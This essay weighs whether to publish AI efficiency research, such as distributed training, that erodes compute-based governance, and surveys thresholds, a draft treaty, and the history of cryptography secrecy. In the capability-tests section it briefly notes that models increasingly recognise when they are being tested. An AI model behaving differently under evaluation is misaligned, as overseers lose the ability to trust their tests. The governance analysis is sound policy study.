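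When weighing the effects of publishing, Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to disregard whether another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They recommend judging the line of research rather than the single paper. The first DiLoCo paper, which described training a model with 400 million parameters, looked harmless by itself in 2023, but researchers have since used methods that grew from it to train a model 30 times as large across four regions.

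They tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, mainly because much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. For an optimiser, the defences that are slow to change are law and hardware. The conclusion still seems right for a method that greatly reduces communication, though not for efficiency work in general.

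### Would withholding help?

Someone who accepts all the premises can still think that withholding efficiency work does harm. Whether it does depends largely on how secrecy affects competition between developers, which is the main subject of Bostrom's 2017 paper.

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas promptly. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders are closer together, and none of them can stop without risking being overtaken. Suppose a developer needs six more months to make a finished system safe. It can take them if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only two months, it would have to give up first place to somebody less careful. A close race also discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower. Publishing efficiency work makes the race closer by spreading methods that would otherwise have given one developer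 an advantage.

The same paper also contains an argument for publishing. Once algorithms are common property, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and governments can control computing power to some extent. A secret breakthrough, by contrast, could put one company far ahead without any sign in its chip purchases. If ten developers all adopt a method that makes training ten times cheaper, the one with the most chips still leads, and a regulator can still identify it by counting chips. But more of the ten can now afford a model of any given ability. Publishing therefore reduces the risk that one company will pull ahead in secret but increases the risk that too many developers will have dangerous models, so the case for it is stronger for researchers who mainly fear the first.

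Bostrom thought that openness might do little harm while advanced AI was far off, because the information would have spread by the critical stage anyway. That was more plausible in 2017 than it is now. In a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, an online commentary, Sandbrink and colleagues warn that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor, or a handful that coordinate, leads progress on it. A few groups led communication-efficient training in 2023, but start-ups now publish such work too. In an early version of their paper, also called *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues add that the principle can still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread. DiLoCo is already public, so applying the principle to it would mean working on verification instead of trying to restrict the paper.

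Sandberg thinks speeding up protective technologies deserves more attention than slowing down dangerous ones, partly because it requires less agreement. A protective project can go ahead with the support of a single funder, whereas withholding dangerous research only works if no group publishes it.

### Capability externalities

Researchers can also misjudge work they regard as safety research, because it may increase a model's general ability as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika call these increases "capabilities externalities". One of their examples is training a model to follow users' preferences, which can increase general ability because users prefer cleverer models. They recommend that researchers measure a method's effects on both a safety goal and general ability, and show that it improves safety relative to general ability. More cautious researchers would aim for methods that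 leave general ability almost unchanged.

Their test would miss much of the harm that efficiency work can do. They suggest measuring general ability by, for example, accuracy at classifying images or scores in video games. A quantised model usually does slightly worse on these measures than the original, and a model trained with DiLoCo does about as well as one trained conventionally. Both methods would therefore seem to have no externality, although they let more people use or train a model of the same ability. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to report how the method changes the cost, memory or bandwidth needed for a fixed level of ability, and which means of governing AI depends on that requirement.

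A good score on a safety benchmark does not show that work advances safety more than capabilities either. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models and finds that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capabilities and with training compute. A better training recipe could therefore raise a model's safety scores only by making the model more capable, and the recipe's inventor could present it as safety research.

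### Magnitudes, forecasts and motives

*Existential Risks* calls a development neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally, but gives no way to measure whether it does. A compression method might help 200 safety researchers run larger models and help three reckless companies do the same. Classifying the method as partly a safety technology and partly a risk-increasing one doesn't show which effect is larger. Sandbrink and colleagues present the principle as only "one lens" for generating options, which people must then assess more broadly. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), still treats the principle as useful only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

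Wishful thinking can also distort forecasts. When asked whether his invention, the machine gun, would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. Researchers who want to publish may convince themselves that their optimiser will mainly help universities.

Bostrom notes that an unusually altruistic group might have good reason to keep its work closed, since openness would bring in less conscientious people. But he adds that most groups will think they are unusually altruistic whether or not they are. The same bias can support publication. The definitions of the four classes allow a paper to be classified as either a safety technology or a risk-increasing one. An engineer whose career depends on the paper has a motive to choose the safety class, while a colleague who has spent years designing a bandwidth limit has a motive to call it risk-increasing.

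## Are these levers worth protecting?

An engineer who calls a new optimiser "risk-increasing" because it weakens a bandwidth limit assumes that the limit does some good and would otherwise have lasted. Many people reject one or both of these assumptions. Some critics think compute is a poor guide to danger. Some developers of decentralised training want to weaken control over compute because they distrust whoever would exercise it.

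### Keeping the option of restraint

People can want to protect the levers without wanting governments to restrict AI now. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may want to restrain AI development later and should avoid losing the ability in the meantime. The paper describes 15 ways in which they could lose it and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Four of them are:

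| Development | Can governments reverse it? | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed training makes small clusters useful for dangerous models | With difficulty | Limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller clusters, use intelligence agencies |
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | Lower the compute threshold, monitor smaller clusters |
| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Monitor inference as well as training |
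| Countries refuse inspections | Yes | Build trust, use less intrusive checks such as satellite images |

Better distributed training still requires chips, so governments can respond by tracking more of them, though this becomes more expensive and intrusive. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known. A regulator can lower a compute threshold faster than it can find scattered chips, but this works only until the threshold reaches the level of ordinary computers. Barnett writes that compute-based governance would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

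Nobody knows how close that point is, so Barnett recommends acting early. Barnett counts the continued publication of distributed training research, including the papers on Decoupled DiLoCo and Covenant-72B, among the signs that time is running out, but doesn't yet ask researchers to withhold anything. The paper's recommendations for now are to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring devices, follow AI capabilities and pursue diplomacy.

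Barnett concedes that these measures are less useful to governments that accept much lower assurance, for example because they rely on legal liability or on companies' own reports. The EU and Californian laws are closer to this approach. A hidden training run could wreck an international halt, but California's transparency reports would keep most of their benefit. Someone who thinks governments will never agree to a halt therefore has much less reason to protect the means of verifying one.

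### What the draft treaty would restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, has drafted an agreement for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, and require approval for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

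The limits on training and on cluster size support each other. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so 16 of them manage about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. The time they need is:

- for 10²² FLOP: about 18 days
- for 10²⁴ FLOP: about five years

The largest unmonitored cluster would therefore take five years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, then after two years the same cluster could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about seven weeks. Training one model across several clusters would also undermine the limit on cluster size. So the treaty has to restrict research as well as chips.

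If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, part of a version of the treaty on the website of a book about the danger of superintelligence, lists five kinds of "Restricted Research":

- better methods of creating frontier models, if they improve capabilities or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI
- distributed or decentralised training, and training methods designed for consumer hardware
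- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international agency would classify each activity as Controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or Banned. Countries could not conduct, fund, teach or publish Banned Research, or allow anyone else to. DiLoCo clearly belongs to the second kind, and a faster attention kernel for training probably belongs to the first. Compression of a finished model is harder to place, because the first kind concerns methods of creating frontier models. The agency could change the definitions as the technology changed.

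Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* covers enforcement. Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, so a researcher who stumbled on a large efficiency gain could report it there instead of publishing it. International inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

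### Could anyone verify a research ban?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 mechanisms that might help countries trust such a ban. Eight target secret projects, 12 target organisations that have declared themselves, five check what known chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

One of the 12 mechanisms is prepublication review, in which high-risk organisations submit results to inspectors before publishing them. Software could do much of the checking. But computer scientists often develop their code in public, so reviewing the finished paper could be too late unless they stopped doing so. Weighing benefits against drawbacks, Scher informally ranks prepublication review eighth in its group. The top-ranked mechanism in that group is having AI systems read all of an organisation's code and report only what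 is relevant to the ban. For detecting secret projects, Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

The hardest cases involve little hardware. Barnett found earlier that eight H100s were enough for about half of recent innovations, so an illicit group could run its experiments on a cluster that inspectors cannot reliably find. As a partial remedy, Scher suggests reviewing the code of every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret project could then discover a better algorithm but could not use it on the world's large clusters.

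A ban could have a large effect even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If gains were proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10% would reduce a rate of 6× a year to 6^0.1, or about 1.2×. A tenfold fall in compute requirements would then take about 13 years instead of 1.3. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers would choose the easiest gains and AI systems could replace some of the missing people. Scher thinks the hardest problem is data centres that inspectors don't know about. That problem would grow if AI systems could do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips.

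Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban and warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face free-speech objections.

### Do thresholds track risk?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that regulators have chosen the wrong quantity to measure, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Some small models easily outperform far larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same number of FLOP also count as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

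According to Hooker, no government had justified choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number. The revoked US executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model exceeded it sixfold but did not clearly pose a different kind of risk from its predecessors.

A developer can also improve a model greatly after training by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A regulator could try to count the compute used to run a model as well, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold that included it would depend on how people use the model. The same model could then be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

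Defenders accept much of this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. It adds that mistakes do little harm if the rule only requires registration, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is true when a threshold catches a harmless model, but missing a dangerous one can do serious harm, and efficiency gains make such misses more common.

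Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends compute thresholds by arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This argument is less convincing now that Anthropic has disclosed that some of the models with which it advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, although the very largest models may still be the most capable.

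Hooker would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year instead of a fixed number, and would rank models on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. A percentile adjusts to industry growth without new legislation. But it is relative, so a model as dangerous as last year's leaders could escape scrutiny this year just because others had overtaken it.

Hooker mainly criticizes compute thresholds as a test of risk, which doesn't show that export controls or limits on clusters are useless. Hooker and MIRI agree that better methods let smaller models do more, but they draw different conclusions. Hooker thinks regulators should rely less on compute, while MIRI thinks regulators should restrict the research that makes compute less informative.

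### Would the levers fail anyway?

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball predicts that compute thresholds will fail. He argues that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, so regulators have to raise it. But as methods improve, small models acquire the abilities that worried regulators in large ones, so raising the threshold defeats its purpose. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that even a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover 81 models by the end of 2028.

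Ball also expects decentralised training to improve because nearly everyone in the field would benefit. Large companies want to combine data centres in different regions, universities and start-ups want to pool scarce chips, and Chinese developers want to get more from the chips they can obtain. Ball warns that trying to control AI anyway could, like the "War on Drugs", drive development out of sight and leave governments with less control than before.

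The best reply comes from a reader's comment under the same Hyperdimensional article. Rules need enforcement, and compute is the least harsh place to enforce them. If a company refuses to test a dangerous model, switching off its data centre is better than imprisoning its staff. People have rights that chips don't, and ideas are very hard to control.

This reply supports governing AI through chips, but it supports the MIRI treaty less well. Once better algorithms threaten the limits on chips, the treaty provides for interviewing researchers, tracking where they live and work, and punishing those who publish, so enforcement falls on people after all. Voluntary restraint avoids this, which may persuade researchers who want compute governance to last but dislike what a government would have to do to preserve it.

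Ball's prediction also leaves open how soon the levers will fail. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, and governments could do a great deal before that gap closes.

### Decentralised training as a safety measure

Alexander Long, who works at the decentralised training company Pluralis, argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that spreading training over many participants would make AI safer. Long imagines a network whose members contribute computing power and receive a share in the finished model. The model's parameters would be divided among them, and assembling a full copy would cost at least as much as training the model again.

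Long expects several benefits. Companies would have less reason to race, because pooled hardware could exceed what any one of them owns. Bitcoin mining, which also pays its participants, used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would use. Smaller countries could own part of a frontier model instead of renting one from abroad. Outsiders would know the training data and methods, so they could check for hidden dangerous behaviour. And because nobody could extract the parameters, people couldn't privately remove the safeguards the way they can with an openly released model.

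Long also identifies the greatest danger, the "No-Off Problem". Like any true peer-to-peer network, this one would have no central servers to switch off, and a profitable model would give participants a reason to stay online. Outsiders might still stop a dangerous training run by flooding it with bad contributions, but only if the network checked contributions imperfectly, so improving its defences against sabotage would also make it harder to stop in an emergency.

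The expected benefits depend on technology that did not exist when Long wrote. No system combined all the properties that large decentralised training needs, and there was no efficient way to prove that a participant had done its share of the work correctly. If parameters can leave the network after all, Long's protection against misuse disappears. The hoped-for scale also increases the danger, because the models would be larger than any company could train and no one could switch them off.

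Toth and Oprisa (2026) show how differently two groups can value the same result. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, they cite Sastry and colleagues for the properties that make compute governable, then write that a decentralised protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly". They present this as a merit because, they argue, whoever controls the largest clusters now controls the frontier.

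Their method divides a model into blocks and has each worker train only one. Each block learns to predict the same text from a version with a different amount of noise, so workers don't have to wait for each other's calculations. After training, the blocks run in sequence as one model. This addresses DiLoCo's memory problem, which is that each worker has to hold the whole model.

BlockTrain's results come from very small models trained on Wikipedia text. The best reached a perplexity of 3.89, compared with about 3.74 for conventional training, while each worker used only a few gigabytes of graphics memory. A shorter run over the public internet used three machines. BlockTrain therefore doesn't threaten a treaty yet, but its inventors would consider it a success if it did, so an appeal to protect compute governance will not persuade them to withhold later versions.

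### Who would control the compute?

Some of the distrust behind such projects is reasonable. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that compute governance could centralise control over an increasingly important technology. Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steering them towards cloud services, which would keep the hardware where governments can track it. Universities and start-ups would then depend on a few large cloud companies, some of which also build frontier models.

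These levers could also concentrate control in a few governments. The United States decides who needs a licence for its chips, and the executive council of MIRI's proposed treaty would start with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule. They think the present course creates more, because advanced AI could itself enable mass surveillance and extreme concentrations of power.

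Weakening the levers would not necessarily spread power, though. About a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, and they would still own them if export controls and thresholds disappeared. They can also adopt any published improvement. The same companies could stay in the lead with less oversight. The fairness argument for publishing is therefore strongest for methods that help small groups much more than large ones, such as BlockTrain's reduction in memory. Kryś and colleagues list less concentrated power as a possible benefit of decentralised AI, along with training on private data that its owners would not give to a company.

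### Evidence that export controls still bind

New chip controls could still slow Chinese developers, which suggests that efficiency has not made such controls irrelevant. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Its competitor Z.AI might have to delay a model with about 3 trillion parameters until 2027. The information comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies, a week after the new US rule took effect.

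If efficiency normally improves 6× a year, it improves by √6, or about 2.4×, in six months. Moonshot would need that much improvement beyond normal progress to avoid the extra six-month delay. Five papers with gains of 1.2× each would provide roughly that, if Moonshot could use them all and had none of them already. This is only an approximation, because release dates depend on more than chips. But it suggests that export controls still matter and that a modest amount of published research could offset them.

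Z.AI is already trying to compensate. In November it released another model, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. The Business Times reports that American companies' safeguards against distillation also contributed to the delay of Z.AI's larger model, so chips were not the only constraint.

Moonshot's earlier success is ambiguous evidence that efficiency can overcome export controls. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that the company's Kimi K3 model approached the performance of leading American systems with comparatively limited computing resources. But a White House official alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, while Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. If the official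 is right, Kimi K3 shows that companies can get banned chips despite the controls, and it is weaker evidence of what they can do without those chips.

Even a lever that works may not make the world safer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Export controls that lengthen this lead allow more time for safety work only if American developers use the lead to slow down.

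### What could replace a lost lever?

**Duties on companies** don't need to depend on a model's training compute. California already uses annual revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish audited figures on how they divide it. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its computing work. They think auditors could limit the error in these figures to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar figures, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well staff can oversee AI agents.

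Efficiency gains would also weaken a limit on the share of its compute a company may use. If methods improve sixfold in a year, 20% of a company's chips can do more than all of them could the year before. Rules like this also don't reach secret projects or networks that no one owns.

**Capability tests** measure danger more directly than compute thresholds do, and they can catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But a regulator can't test a model before it exists. Barnett also notes that tests often miss important abilities, and Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls it misguided to debate which kind of threshold is better, and recommends using capability thresholds to supplement compute thresholds. It also describes "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms, as promising.

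Kaplan discusses an intermediate measure proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would set common limits based on pre-training loss (prediction error) and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient algorithm would reach a limit with fewer chips, but the limit would still apply. However, pre-training loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which caused three Claude models with almost the same pre-training results to differ in capability.

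**Oversight of use** would be the last lever, applied after somebody has trained a dangerous model. Cloud companies can screen what customers do with their chips, and developers can screen requests to their own models. Barnett thinks this is much harder than controlling training, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few. Compression further reduces the hardware needed. Nobody can prove to a rival country that every copy of the model is gone.

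These substitutes work best on large companies that operate openly, which are also the easiest to regulate through compute. None of them fully replaces the ability to find and count chips when developers are hidden or uncooperative.

### What is a short extension worth?

If a lever will eventually fail, withholding a method can only delay the failure. The delay is valuable if it allows something to happen that could not happen after the lever fails. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that governments conclude a treaty that relies on the lever. Six more months would then add about 2.5 percentage points to the chance that they conclude it before the lever fails.

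Withholding a single paper usually achieves much less. In the rough calculation of what one publication changes, an ordinary 1.2× gain brought developers forward by 0.9 days and a major new route by 141 days. If withholding the work keeps the lever usable for that much longer, the chance of a timely treaty rises by about 0.01 percentage points for the ordinary gain and 1.9 for the new route. Someone who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10%, and thinks a treaty would halve it, would estimate that withholding reduces the risk by about six in a million in the first case and one in a thousand in the second. A modest benefit to safety research could outweigh the first reduction, but it would take a large one to outweigh the second.

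The calculation assumes that the lever keeps working once the treaty is in force. That requires research limits like those in Article VIII, because the treaty would soon start to fail if research continued freely. A delay can also do harm if governments conclude from it that the lever is sound and put off developing alternatives. A researcher who withholds a method to buy time therefore has reason to tell regulators privately that the lever is weaker than it looks.

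## What happened when governments tried to restrain cryptography research?

In the 1970s American officials asked scientists to hold back research on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, because it threatened the government's ability to read foreign messages. Few other cases test so directly whether researchers can preserve a government's power by publishing less. In 2026 officials reportedly made a similar request to AI companies.

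### The letter and the secrecy order

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. Until the mid-1970s, it had little competition from American academic cryptographers. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line anyone can tap. In 1977, a group at MIT published RSA, a practical cipher based on related ideas.

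That July an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, about a symposium planned for October. He warned that the papers might count as exporting technical data about weapons, which required a licence. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought publishing would not in itself break the law. Neither the rules on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified work on codes. The Arms Export Control Act was less clear, because on a broad reading it applied to a talk that foreigners might hear. Hellman had earlier tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which areas to avoid.

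The symposium went ahead. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

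The next attempt had clear legal force. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university. The following April the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order, which a 1951 law allows it to do when disclosing an invention might harm national security. Davida could have gone to prison for discussing the device. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within about two months.

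In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before publishing cryptographic ideas. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, urged Congress to clarify the government's role in public cryptography. Inman first wanted a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. That proposal was "dead on arrival", according to an NSA history that a reader quotes in the comments under Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014).

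### Voluntary review

Inman then made the case in public, which was unusual for a director of the NSA. In a speech in January 1979, he argued that unrestrained discussion of cryptography could damage both of the agency's jobs, because foreign governments might adopt better codes or learn how to attack American ones. The evidence for this was secret, so scientists had to take his claim on trust.

There was little trust between researchers and the NSA. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* recounts how the NSA tried to fund mathematical research for which scientists had sought money from the civilian National Science Foundation. The story made the front page of the *New York Times* in August 1980. One of the scientists, RSA co-inventor Leonard Adleman, did not want an intelligence agency as a sponsor.

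By then the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had convened a Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Its nine members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's own general counsel. Denning (1981) published the *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* in the main journal of the computing profession. The group proposed a trial of voluntary prepublication review:

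1. The NSA tells researchers what kinds of papers it would like to see.
2. Authors who are willing send it their manuscripts.
3. The NSA replies promptly. It may ask for changes, a delay or no publication at all, and explains why as far as secrecy allows.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director chooses two members, and the president's science adviser chooses the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.
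5. The committee gives its advice, and the author decides.

Only Davida dissented. He argued that restraints would drive people away from a field that businesses and citizens needed to protect their data, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. He also doubted that "cryptography" could be separated from the rest of computer science, since much of computer science uses the same mathematics.

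The scheme reportedly covered around 200 papers in its first few years, and the NSA asked for changes in fewer than ten. That may be because few papers were dangerous, or because researchers never submitted the most sensitive ones. The public also could not judge whether the changes had protected anything.

Voluntary review faded, without any formal defeat, because the field outgrew it. Cryptographers founded their own annual conference in 1981 and an international association soon afterwards, and many of the new authors worked outside the United States. A 1989 case showed how little one refusal to publish could achieve by then. Xerox had submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, the NSA objected, and Xerox agreed not to publish. But a copy sent to reviewers reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

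Official opinion had also shifted. In 1982 a National Academies panel on scientific secrecy in general concluded that technical achievement would do more for the country's security than restricting open research. In 1985 President Reagan made it federal policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use formal classification where secrecy was necessary. Congress never settled the matter for cryptography. Pierce (1984) was still calling for legislation in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, three years after the Study Group reported.

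### The export fight

The government had more success restricting products than research. Encryption software counted as a munition, so American companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the 1990s, licences were usually easy to get only for software with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², possible values. A machine that tests ten million keys a second can try them all in about 30 hours, whereas trying every 128-bit key at that speed would take about 10²⁴ years.

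Export controls also held back encryption inside the United States, because many companies didn't want to maintain a version of their products with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. This happened without any law against using encryption there, and without anyone having to review a paper.

Free software was harder to stop. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. The export rules covered software on a disk but not the same text on paper.

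Two academics challenged this distinction in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and learned that he would need a licence. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. Both argued that source code is speech and that requiring a licence is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. American courts accept prior restraints only in exceptional circumstances.

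| Court | Ruling | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein*, federal district court, 1996–1997 | Source code is speech, and the licensing system is an unconstitutional prior restraint | The government appealed |
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit panel, May 1999 | Agreed with the district court, by two votes to one | The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September in order to rehear the case, and never issued another on the question |
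| *Junger*, federal district court, July 1998 | Source code is mainly functional, so the rules can stand | The Sixth Circuit reversed it |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, April 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code | It still stands, but the court left open whether the rules were constitutional and sent the case back |

The appellate opinion in *Bernstein*, often cited as establishing that code is speech, has had no force since 1999. The government rewrote the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 the district judge dismissed what was left of the case because officials showed no sign of enforcing the new rules against Bernstein. The appellate decision in *Junger* is binding, but only on federal courts in four states. The judges in that case also accepted that code does things as well as expressing ideas, and that national security could justify some regulation of what it does.

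Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could sell consumer encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could post encryption source code publicly if they sent the government a copy or the web address. The lawsuits contributed to the change, as did software companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors and had allies in Congress.

### What export law means for an efficiency paper

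The main American export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, have two exclusions that matter to AI researchers. The first is for published technology and software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. It also covers a manuscript that an author sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it.

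The second exclusion covers what researchers learn during fundamental research, provided they intend to publish it. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

These exclusions reverse earlier practice. As the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains, officials had used export rules on technical data to limit what scientists presented at open meetings in the United States, on the theory that sharing such data with a foreigner in the audience counted as an export.

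Researchers therefore do not need an export licence to post a paper on communication-efficient training or to openly release ordinary training code, though some published encryption software still has conditions attached. Under these exclusions, the department that restricts sales of AI chips to China cannot stop a paper that makes the chips less necessary. To stop it, the government would have to change the rules, classify work that it controls, or get a new law from Congress, and a court would probably treat any of these as a prior restraint if it applied to private researchers.

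Because of these exclusions, a researcher who shares a sensitive result with a few trusted people may need legal advice that someone who posts it publicly does not. The export rules can apply to a method that its inventor keeps secret, because it is neither published nor being prepared for publication. Whether sharing it requires a licence depends on how the rules classify the technology and who receives it, and explaining it to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. Accepting a government veto over publication can also take a project out of the fundamental-research exclusion.

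### The findings of 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes intended to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

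The companies had reported the findings to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the results and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement does not mention a pause in research.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of 6 December, wrote that the administration had asked the laboratories to stop work in this area and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China might steal the results. Reuters published a more detailed account the same day, which Geo News in Pakistan ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had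 all paused at the NSA's request, and one said that Anthropic had been waiting since October.

| Claim | Standing on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and told the government | Confirmed by the government, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the details | Confirmed by both |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Reported by several news organisations; neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed it |
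| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Reported by Reuters; Axios calls it unclear |
| Researchers may need security clearances, and the NSA may get a first look at significant findings | Reported by Reuters as proposals, with no known legal basis or enforcer |
| The weakness affects a particular widely used code | Outside experts' inferences and one anonymous tip |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to endorsing restrictions on a podcast, where he called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it and said officials were right to decide "who sees what when". His remarks are consistent with a request to pause, but don't confirm one. Anthropic released papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many post-quantum codes, on 30 November, so whatever the companies agreed to did not cover every publication. Anthropic says the papers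 are unrelated to the secret findings.

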